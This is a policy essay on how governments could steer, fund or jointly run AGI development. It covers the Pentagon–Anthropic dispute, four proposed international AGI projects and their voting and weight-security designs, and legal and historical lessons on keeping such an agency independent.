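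*Youngstown* would probably protect an AI firm less well than it protected the steel companies. The government could return a steel mill more or less as it found it, but in eight weeks officials could copy a model's weights many times and train new versions. Nobody could be sure afterwards that they had deleted every copy. A court would have to stop the seizure within days to give the firm much protection.

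The remaining provisions of the Defense Production Act are broad. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains its main powers of compulsion. A president can put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, which agencies do regularly. The Act also authorises presidents to make a company accept a contract and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are unclear.

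Rozenshtein, a law professor, was writing the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The company's contract barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Hegseth wanted those limits removed. The government could argue that Claude without the contractual limits was the same product on different terms, and Rozenshtein thinks the wording of the allocation power slightly favours that view. An order to retrain Claude without its built-in restrictions would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the regulations, by default, let companies reject orders for things they do not supply. Forced retraining might also breach the First Amendment if courts treat a developer's training choices as expression.

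An order to build AGI would have the same weakness, since no company supplies AGI yet. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government could get round this by compelling firms to accept contracts for a central project, then using the allocation power to give that project a monopoly on compute. A literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but experts dispute whether it would work without approval from Congress or the courts. The firms would still own the models they had already trained.

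Congress also controls the Act's funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for the Act's programmes in 2027, including $6.8 billion for chemicals and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Congress must normally pass a separate law to allow purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million to fix a single industrial shortage, so a president could not quietly pay for an AGI programme this way.

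Most of the Act's powers are also temporary. They lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) set their next expiry date at 11 December 2026. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew them until 2031 and limit the compulsory powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit would be fairly loose, because presidents can easily declare national emergencies and often keep them in force for years.

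The government seldom has to use the Act against an unwilling company. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes how officials made "friendly" use of it during the Covid-19 pandemic by working out with industry what was needed. The Act can also work as a threat. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth might not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour.

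### Influence without ownership

The threat did not change Anthropic's behaviour. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The following January, Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused. According to a court's account cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

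Hegseth was calling Anthropic a security risk while threatening to use a law meant for products essential to national defence. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that these positions are hard to reconcile.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk designation made under the other law. The 2–1 majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing military work.

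That fear is an argument for public ownership, since anyone who rents a model depends on the company that trains it. But the Pentagon's victory gave it no control over Claude's weights. The Pentagon could only stop using the model and bar its contractors from using it in their work for the department. The pressure may have worked better on the rest of the industry. Rozenshtein cites reports that other leading AI companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

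The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, seems to have used quieter methods. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked the labs to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further research to be done by a small team working closely with it. The NSA disputed these reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

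VandeHei claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime but approves of it. He does not name the models or say what legal power the administration used, so it is hard to know whether the firms had any choice.

If the report is accurate, the government already has some say over what firms release, even though it owns none of them. Secrecy makes that power hard to challenge. Anthropic could sue over the supply-chain label because the Pentagon had made a formal decision, but when a firm quietly agrees to a private request, courts and voters have nothing to examine.

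Firms also have reasons to cooperate. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that firms may need government help to protect their model weights from determined foreign states. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most capable models thoroughly.

In October 2026 President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that the force will coordinate federal work on AI, but that Trump did not say what powers it would have.

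### How China steers its firms

The Chinese government controls its AI firms more tightly, but it does not own most of the leading ones. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a private hedge fund. By contrast, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that state-owned enterprises made up 54% of the market value of the 100 largest listed Chinese companies in June 2024.

China's government influences AI developers through approval requirements, investment and small shareholdings. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. Government funds have invested in developers such as Zhipu. A state body also holds 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which lets it appoint one of the three directors.

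The government also plays a part in the firms' publishing their weights. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes this as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. The committee wants Congress to fund an American alternative, so it has a reason to stress the state's role. Publishing weights also makes commercial sense for firms that are short of chips, because users can run the models on their own machines.

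The US and China differ most in what happens to a company that resists. Anthropic publicly refused the defence secretary, took the government to court twice and won once. In 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese payments company Ant Group, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they halted Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, and Ant spent the next few years restructuring to satisfy them. Even so, the Chinese government does not have exclusive control of its firms' open-weight models, which anyone, including the NSA, can download.

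## What would a programme run by several countries look like?

If one country built AGI, foreigners would have no vote over it and no guaranteed share of the gains. Some researchers therefore want several states to build it together, and four of their designs are detailed enough to compare. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, describes "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). This project would have nine founding countries and sell shares like a company. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a mainly European laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an American-led partnership of allied governments and firms. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*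 (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would give a single international body the exclusive right to develop advanced AI.

| | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI | Allied partnership | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The US and eight allies; others can buy in | EU and EEA states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | The US, its allies, and leading AI and chip firms | Any state that signs the treaty |
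| Money | Members buy shares | €30–35 billion over three years, mostly public | Governments and firms share the cost | Member states pay; the paper sets no budget |
| Votes | In proportion to shares; the US has 52% | One representative per state, with votes partly weighted by contribution | The US decides after consulting the others | The paper gives no rule |
| Sites | Half of the computing in the US, half in other founding countries | A secure central site and hubs across Europe | Probably all in the US | One secure site, perhaps in Singapore |
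| Weights | Each founder holds an encrypted part | The laboratory publishes or licenses safer models and keeps the most dangerous | The project holds them and may pass copies to licensed bodies in member countries | They stay in the secure site |
| Outsiders | Shares and access, if they train no frontier models | Partial membership or joint research | Undecided | They can join; those that refuse lose access to AI chips |
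| China | May join, but not as a founder | Very unlikely to become a full member | Excluded, but can check some of the work | Could lead the project with the US |

### How the real Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. It chose an international one, partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. It also wanted to stop AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the US, from building a private system that mainly served rich countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the US and its allies signed an agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

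Each member's votes depended on its international telephone traffic. The US started with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined, so it could block anything. But important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the US had to persuade at least one European government. On some questions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members still disagreed after 60 days. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

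The US got these terms by promising to renegotiate them. The Europeans accepted a weak position for a few years because both sides expected Europe's satellite technology to catch up. The renegotiated rules of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and began to move management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and it became a private company in 2001.

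Forethought wants people to consider Intelsat as a model for AGI alongside the Manhattan Project and CERN, because AGI, like satellite communication, will probably have mostly commercial uses. It does not claim that Intelsat is clearly the better model, and it admits that AGI will matter more to armies and that governments know less about AI than they did about satellites. The risks also differ. When a satellite failed, customers lost telephone calls and investors lost money, but a stolen or badly designed AGI could hurt people in countries that never joined the project.

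The promise to renegotiate may not work well for an AGI project either. It worked for the Europeans because they grew stronger while they waited. Forethought's draft treaty would also be temporary, lasting until 2045 or five years after the project builds AGI, whichever comes first. By then the US might be much stronger than its partners and have no reason to accept a cap of 40%.

### Intelsat for AGI

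The founders would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to chipmaking (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Forethought leaves out Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, because China would be less likely to join if Taiwan were a founder. Taiwan could still buy shares under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for chip factories.

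The US would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in "good standing", meaning those that do not attack members or train frontier models without permission. The project would help pay for successive models by selling the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. It would hire one or more firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

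Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations. The project's own runs would be perhaps three to ten times larger than any that would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because it wants the project to have a lead long enough to stop at dangerous moments, but the trade-off is worthwhile only if the members do stop.

The US could settle most questions alone with its 52% of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which firm gets the contract, what limits to build into the AI's values, when to deploy a model and whether to publish its weights. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving allies real influence over only a few decisions would provide most of the benefits of an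 international project, and that the US is more likely to accept a plan that leaves it in charge day to day.

Suppose the US wants to publish a model's weights. The table assumes that the eight smaller founders divide their 15% equally (1.875% each) and that no other shareholder supports the proposal.

| Who votes in favour | Founders in favour | Share of votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 1 of 9 | 52% | Fails |
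| All the Five Eyes countries | 5 of 9 | 59.5% | Fails |
| The Five Eyes countries and South Korea | 6 of 9 | 61.4% | Enough founders, but fails on votes |
| All nine founders | 9 of 9 | 67% | Passes |
| Everyone except the US | 8 of 9 | 48% | Fails |

The US could therefore lose a vote on its own proposal, but the other shareholders could never impose a decision on it. If they all wanted to pause a training run and the US did not, they would have at most 48% of the votes, and the run would continue.

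These sums assume that every share carries a vote, but under Forethought's rules companies' shares do not. If companies bought the whole 23%, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes. That is just over two-thirds, so the allies' only remaining protection would be the rule that six founders must agree. Forethought's draft treaty omits that rule, apparently by oversight, so as written it could let the US make even the major decisions alone.

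### Kill switches and divided weights

Voting rights would mean little if the US could take over the data centres once AGI was running in them. Forethought suggests that the leaders of every founding country have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights so that nobody could decrypt them without the consent of six founders.

Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography, could do this. A computer hides the key as one point on a curve and gives each founder a different point on it. Any six points are enough to work out the curve, and with it the key. Five points reveal nothing about the key, because every possible key lies on some curve that passes through those five points.

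The method protects stored weights better than weights in use. Chips normally need a model's weights in readable form to run it, so soldiers who seized a working data centre might get the weights without anyone else's approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a partial remedy: chips that begin a large training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. Engineers would first have to develop such chips.

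In the footnotes to another version of the plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author doubts that the US would accept the kill switches. A milder alternative is to let each founding country own some of the chips and destroy only its own. But if Germany owned 2% of the chips, destroying them would hardly slow the project.

### What outsiders and allies would get

Non-member countries in good standing could buy cheap but restricted access to the models and trade in products that AI had made. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Half of the non-members' 10% stake would be split equally between countries and half by population. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, and 180 countries with a total of 7 billion people qualified, Nigeria would receive $1.9 billion a year, or about $8 for each of its roughly 230 million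 people. The US would receive $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person, although it would also have paid for just over half of the project.

A country that trained a frontier model without permission would lose all these benefits and be shut out of AI-related trade. It is less clear what would happen to a member that broke its promise about sovereignty, since outsiders would have no votes to punish it with.

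Forethought thinks the US might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and get priority access to chips. It also lists threats that allies could make if the US refused, such as withholding chip-making machines or forbidding their citizens to work on American AI. At the extreme, some countries could threaten to bomb data centres. Forethought admits that many of these ideas are far outside what is likely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. Even so, it is hard to imagine South Korea threatening the US, which defends it against North Korea.

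Forethought published the plan as unfinished work that it does not intend to continue. The author expects many of the details to be wrong and worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and too much power in one place. The author has also become more hesitant about the plan since first writing it, partly because firms may have enough commercial reason to make AI safe. Some of the background research is thin. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) is based on about 20 hours of work, and much of its information comes from conversations with language models.

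### CERN and its European namesake

European governments founded CERN in 1954, when particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. Large AI data centres raise a similar problem, which is why people who want an international AI laboratory often mention CERN. But CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research*, bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. CERN can be this open because its discoveries have little military value, whereas an AGI laboratory that followed the same rule would have to give its most dangerous models to everyone.

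Petropoulos and colleagues propose a laboratory that would be named after CERN and pool money as CERN does, but much of the rest of its design would differ. It would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy. They do not expect it to match the most advanced systems at first, but want it to be capable of surpassing them eventually. It would need €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Europe's new EFAI laboratory is starting with a small fraction of that total.

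A board of politicians, one from each member state, would appoint the director, admit new members and approve major decisions to scale up or release a model. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a large majority. The European Commission might have a seat to break ties. Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians over scientists because they think AI is already political and would rather governments' influence be open than hidden. They would keep the board out of daily management and decisions about funding individual projects, in case members favoured their own industries.

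Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians:

- The **Mission Alignment Board** would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish parts of its audits. It would also write a plan for tightening the laboratory's governance as AI became more powerful, with the triggers set in advance.
- The **Scaling and Deployment Board** would advise on whether to build larger models and whom to give them to. It would help write the safety and security rules and check that staff followed them.

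The politicians would appoint the first members of both boards and have the final say. The experts could therefore warn governments against releasing a dangerous model but could not stop them.

Full members would vote and have access to sensitive research. Partial members would pay less and take part only in work with lower security requirements. Teams at a secure central site would do the sensitive work, while partner institutions and computing hubs elsewhere in Europe would do the rest, so that more countries benefited. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license their weights to approved firms. It would run the most dangerous models itself and sell access to them.

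The legal basis would be Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU set up "joint undertakings" for research. The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, compared six existing institutions on behalf of the think tank and found this form the most suitable. A joint undertaking can take private money, admit countries outside the EU and pay competitive salaries. It is also quick to create. EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for Europe, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a new treaty organisation like CERN usually takes years to set up.

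EuroHPC is a less encouraging example of hiring. The EU's auditors reported that it had only 36 staff after missing its recruitment target in 2023. Petropoulos and colleagues blame unclear governance and restrictive employment rules that EuroHPC adopted voluntarily. Article 187 also puts the UK, Switzerland and Canada at a disadvantage, although the plan treats them as equal founders. An EU regulation would create the laboratory, and EU governments could amend that regulation without the other three, so a treaty would protect them better.

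Petropoulos and colleagues call the blueprint a starting point. They spent five months on it and found little research and few experts on how to design institutions for advanced AI.

### An American project with allies

Haydn Belfield, the Cambridge researcher who proposed the allied partnership, thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a closer comparison than CERN because AI is much more useful to armies than particle physics is. The US leads the F-35 programme and Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft, while allies contribute money and parts. Each ally belongs to one of three tiers, which determines how much technology it receives, which contracts it can bid for and when it gets its aircraft. Belfield notes that the programme is notorious for delays and rising costs.

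The partners in the AI project would include European allies, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with firms such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They would start with a pilot, promising to buy the next generation of AI chips and using them to train one frontier model. If that went well, they would pay for a larger data centre and then an even larger one. Eventually chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the partnership. Private firms would then have to join it or settle for smaller models, although no law would ban them from building large ones.

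The project could let people in member countries use its models remotely, or send the weights to licensed companies and agencies there. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. Inspectors would check that licensees did not copy the weights or give the model dangerous new abilities.

Belfield considers several ways of voting and expects the US to reject them all, because it could lose a vote or be unable to act. Allies would instead negotiate terms before joining, give their opinions afterwards and leave if they were unhappy. They would have some leverage, because the US needs Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories. In theory they could use these to build a rival project, but Belfield doubts that allies in East Asia could manage without American protection.

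Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an arms race and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and the first place for legitimacy is hard to reconcile with allies paying for the project without getting a vote.

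The allies also have historical reasons to be wary. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the US denied them the bomb after the war. In 2019 the US expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, which Turkey had helped to pay for, because it had bought Russian air defences. If an ally quit the AI partnership in protest, its share of the data centres would remain on American soil.

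Belfield does not claim to have settled the matter and acknowledges that the partnership would concentrate power and be more bureaucratic than a market. The plan also depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. If much smaller data centres could train equally good models, countries would have less reason to share the cost, and chipmakers would have less control over who could compete.

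### One laboratory for the world

MAGIC goes furthest. States that signed its treaty would ban everyone outside MAGIC from training large models and order cloud companies to enforce the ban. They would also stop exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to sign or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on compute and argues that its researchers could then work without being drawn into a race.

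Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations for MAGIC in 2023. GPT-4, the leading model that year, used roughly 20 times as much, according to the estimate in Belfield's paper. Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. As programmers find ways to do more with less compute, MAGIC would have to lower its limit, and inspectors would have to watch many more data centres.

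MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe. They would slowly build more capable models if they succeeded and stop if they failed. They would work in isolation from the internet, undergo strict background checks and face prison for revealing secrets. Members would share the results, starting with scientific advances such as new medicines, which are easy to pass on once discovered.

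The paper cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries stopped making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers could replace those chemicals at a modest cost, and a country that cheated gained little, whereas one that secretly built AGI while everyone else obeyed the ban could gain an enormous military advantage.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single laboratory might find fewer good ideas than many competing ones, so they also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They warn that the laboratory's safety research could be dangerous if it leaked, because a technique that made small models more capable might do the same for large ones. They do not discuss whether governments would agree to the plan. This is its biggest weakness, because a ban on everyone else's work needs more cooperation than any of the other three designs.

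### A few allies or the whole world?

The nine founding countries of Intelsat for AGI have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. A project under the United Nations could represent almost everyone, so it would have a much better claim to make decisions that affect the whole world. Forethought prefers the smaller group because it thinks the US would never give up so much power to a UN project. It also expects a UN project to make more concessions to authoritarian governments and to get stuck in the Security Council, where the US, China, Russia, France and the UK each have a veto.

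Giving every country one vote would avoid the vetoes but create a different kind of unfairness. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) estimates that about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the US.

Forethought also argues that a coalition of democracies achieves most of what matters. Going from one ruler to a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, whereas going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it only about tenfold. But comparing multiples makes the second step look small, even though it adds more than 7 billion people. Another argument rests on a survey in 24 countries, in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the army. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition, though this is weak evidence of how a country's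 diplomats would vote on AI.

Speed is a stronger reason to start with a small group of countries. The US deliberately kept the Intelsat talks out of the UN, fearing that the Soviet Union would delay them and that developing countries would demand equal votes. A small group agreed in two years, and many developing countries joined later. If AGI is very close, even two years may be too long, which is one reason the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested leaving the work to companies whose shares people around the world could buy.

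However, the Soviet Union did not matter much to Intelsat. The rival network it launched in 1971 stayed small and did not make Intelsat's satellites any less safe. China, by contrast, already has strong AI firms. If a coalition without China slowed down to test its models, a Chinese project could overtake it, and the fear of this might stop the coalition from slowing down.

Belfield still calls a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of espionage. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a compromise in which many countries join the ban on large training runs but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. China could then accept limits on its own AI without seeing American secrets, if it could check that the Americans were obeying the limits too. Belfield would offer some of those checks, including edited safety results and perhaps inspections,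 but would also keep the best chips from China. Chinese leaders would probably see the chip restrictions as an attempt to hold their country back. Forethought would let China buy voting shares, but even if China bought the entire 23% on sale, it could not block a major decision without help from other members.

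## What rules and safeguards would a public programme need?

A public AGI programme could go wrong whoever owns it and however its members vote. For example, a president might order a release just before an election, managers might hide a failed safety test from the legislature that funds them, or an official might secretly have a model trained to favour the governing party. Some safeguards limit politicians' control over the programme and others let outsiders check its work, but these aims often conflict.

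### Keeping politicians at a distance

Lawmakers who want an independent agency usually give its leaders fixed terms, allow their removal only for cause, fund the agency separately and write its purpose into law.

Fixed terms stop a new president from replacing everyone on taking office. They work best if they are long and end at different times. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, have 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years. A president should therefore be able to replace only two governors in four years. But governors often leave early, and a president can encourage this by making the job unpleasant.

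Removal "for cause" means that a president must show misconduct or neglect, and cannot dismiss officials for decisions he dislikes. The obvious way around this rule is to use an accusation of misconduct as a pretext. In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an accusation of mortgage fraud from before she took office. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court observed that if any alleged misstep were enough to remove governors, they would bear this in mind when they voted.

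Separate funding gives an agency only limited protection from politicians who want to cut off its money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices American lenders, is funded through the Federal Reserve and does not need an annual vote in Congress. But in February 2025 an acting director chosen by Trump declined to draw the next instalment, and a few months later Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

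A legal mandate is meant to stop an agency from drifting into other work, such as domestic surveillance. A vague mandate like "build safe and beneficial AGI" would permit almost any project, so a list of prohibitions would probably work better. A court could enforce a ban on using the models to monitor political opponents more easily than it could decide whether a model was beneficial.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

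The US Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president but has no general rule for dismissing officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that President Woodrow Wilson could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. It limited this power in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, without citing any of the grounds listed in the law ("inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office"). Humphrey died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court sided with the executor because it thought the FTC's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than a president's.

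Congress relied on this decision to protect the leaders of dozens of agencies from being fired without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes how the Court later narrowed the decision. By 2020 the Court accepted such protection only for expert commissions without much executive power and for junior officers with limited duties.

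In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. ABA Journal describes this as part of a wider campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who carry out the law are using the president's power, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the Court treated all of this as executive power.

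Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the decision upset more than a century of practice and would cause "chaos" in the lower courts because it left so many questions open.

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day, by 5 to 4. The majority in Cook's case held that a president must give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that courts can keep the governor in office during a lawsuit. It reasoned that the Federal Reserve continues a tradition dating from 1791, when the first Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private stockholders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), this is the only exception so far for senior executive officials. The Court may look for similar precedents from the country's founding in future cases,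 according to the report, but there is none for an AI laboratory.

### What the ruling leaves for an AGI agency

An agency that licensed or fined private AI developers would clearly use executive power, so a president could dismiss its leaders at will. There is a stronger case for protecting the director of a laboratory that only trained models. The Supreme Court emphasised powers that agencies use against private parties, which such a laboratory would not use, and it declined to define the outer limits of executive power. But the director would spend tens of billions of dollars of federal money on a technology with great military value, and the present Court seems very unlikely to make a president keep a director he did not trust.

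Bodies that only investigate and report may be easier to protect. The Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which it described as helping Congress to legislate. If later courts build on that contrast, Congress could protect officials who warn about a dangerous model but not those who can stop it.

Congress could also have a contractor run the laboratory, as at Los Alamos. The director would then be the contractor's employee, whom a president could not dismiss directly. The department in charge could still end the contract or refuse to approve the director, so this arrangement would delay political pressure without preventing it.

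Delay can be valuable, but it can also favour the president. Slaughter waited 15 months from her dismissal to the final ruling. An AI developer can train and release several models in that time. By the time a safety official won such a case, the project might already have deployed the model she had objected to.

Congress would therefore need to choose carefully which powers to give an AGI agency. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, warned that Congress had given agencies vast powers on the assumption that presidents would not control them. A president would probably veto a law that took those powers back, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. In *Justice Gorsuch's Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress*, Torti (2026) urges Congress to assert its full authority over the federal bureaucracy now.

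The ruling does not apply outside the United States. The British Parliament could protect the head of an AGI agency with an ordinary law, although a later Parliament could repeal it just as easily.

### Who should have the last word?

Roberts also argued that independence weakens democracy. In his view, commissioners who do not fear the president become more obedient to Congress, and voters can no longer tell whom to blame and vote out when things go wrong, as they could if one elected person were in charge.

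Accountability to voters is a good safeguard for ordinary policies, which the next president can reverse, but a weaker one for AGI, because a serious mistake might be permanent. A president in a final term also does not face the voters again, and voters cannot blame anyone for decisions they never hear about.

A board of five experts with complete control over AGI would be hard to defend, since nobody elected them. A reasonable compromise would let elected politicians set the programme's goals and budget, and let the experts block a model only on safety grounds. Politicians could override a block, provided they did so openly. The British Treasury's emergency power over monetary policy works roughly like this, because ministers have to put the order before Parliament. A president who had to publish an order overriding a safety block would at least be clearly responsible for the decision.

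### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over from the Manhattan Project, and made it about as independent as an American agency could be. Five civilian commissioners ran it, and by law a president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

Congress ended the US government's monopoly on nuclear technology in 1954 because it wanted a private nuclear power industry. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over safety regulation, the new law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue making weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from radiation. The NRC's *History* describes how the AEC tried to ensure safety without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

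The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted the nuclear industry to succeed, and this affected what it told the public. In 1957 a study for the AEC estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s produced much worse figures for larger reactors, and the AEC did not publish it until 1973. The official in charge of developing reactors also controlled much of the money for safety research and gave priority to a new type of reactor. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the AEC and its own laboratories testified that they had doubts about the emergency cooling systems in plants it was licensing.

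During the 1960s, critics attacked the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, both supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate the industry. The House of Representatives voted 372 to 1 for the final bill to split the AEC. Its successors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate research agency, began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

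In a blog post marking nearly 40 years since the split, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) credited it with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", though the commission has an obvious interest in that conclusion. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential inquiry found that some of the AEC's old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator.

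Protecting the AEC from the president did not help with any of this, because the pressure came from the agency's own goals. An AGI agency would probably face stronger pressure. If it spent $50 billion on a model, its leaders would have to tell Congress that the money was well spent and also decide whether the model was too dangerous to use. Even honest leaders would find it hard to keep those judgements separate.

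The split also left the government's weapons plants without an outside regulator, a gap that is especially relevant to AGI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed private power stations, but the Department of Energy continued to judge the safety of its own weapons plants. Some of the worst pollution came from those plants. At Hanford in 1949, operators deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret test, and the public learned of it only in 1986. In 1988 Congress created an outside body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, to inspect the weapons plants. The board can make recommendations, but the department can reject them.

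A government AGI project would resemble Hanford, the US government's plutonium production site, more than a private power station. The agency that ran Hanford also oversaw its safety. The agency that builds AGI should therefore not judge its safety. A separate safety agency needs authority over the government's own laboratories from the start, and it needs its own researchers and compute so that it doesn't have to rely on what the builders tell it.

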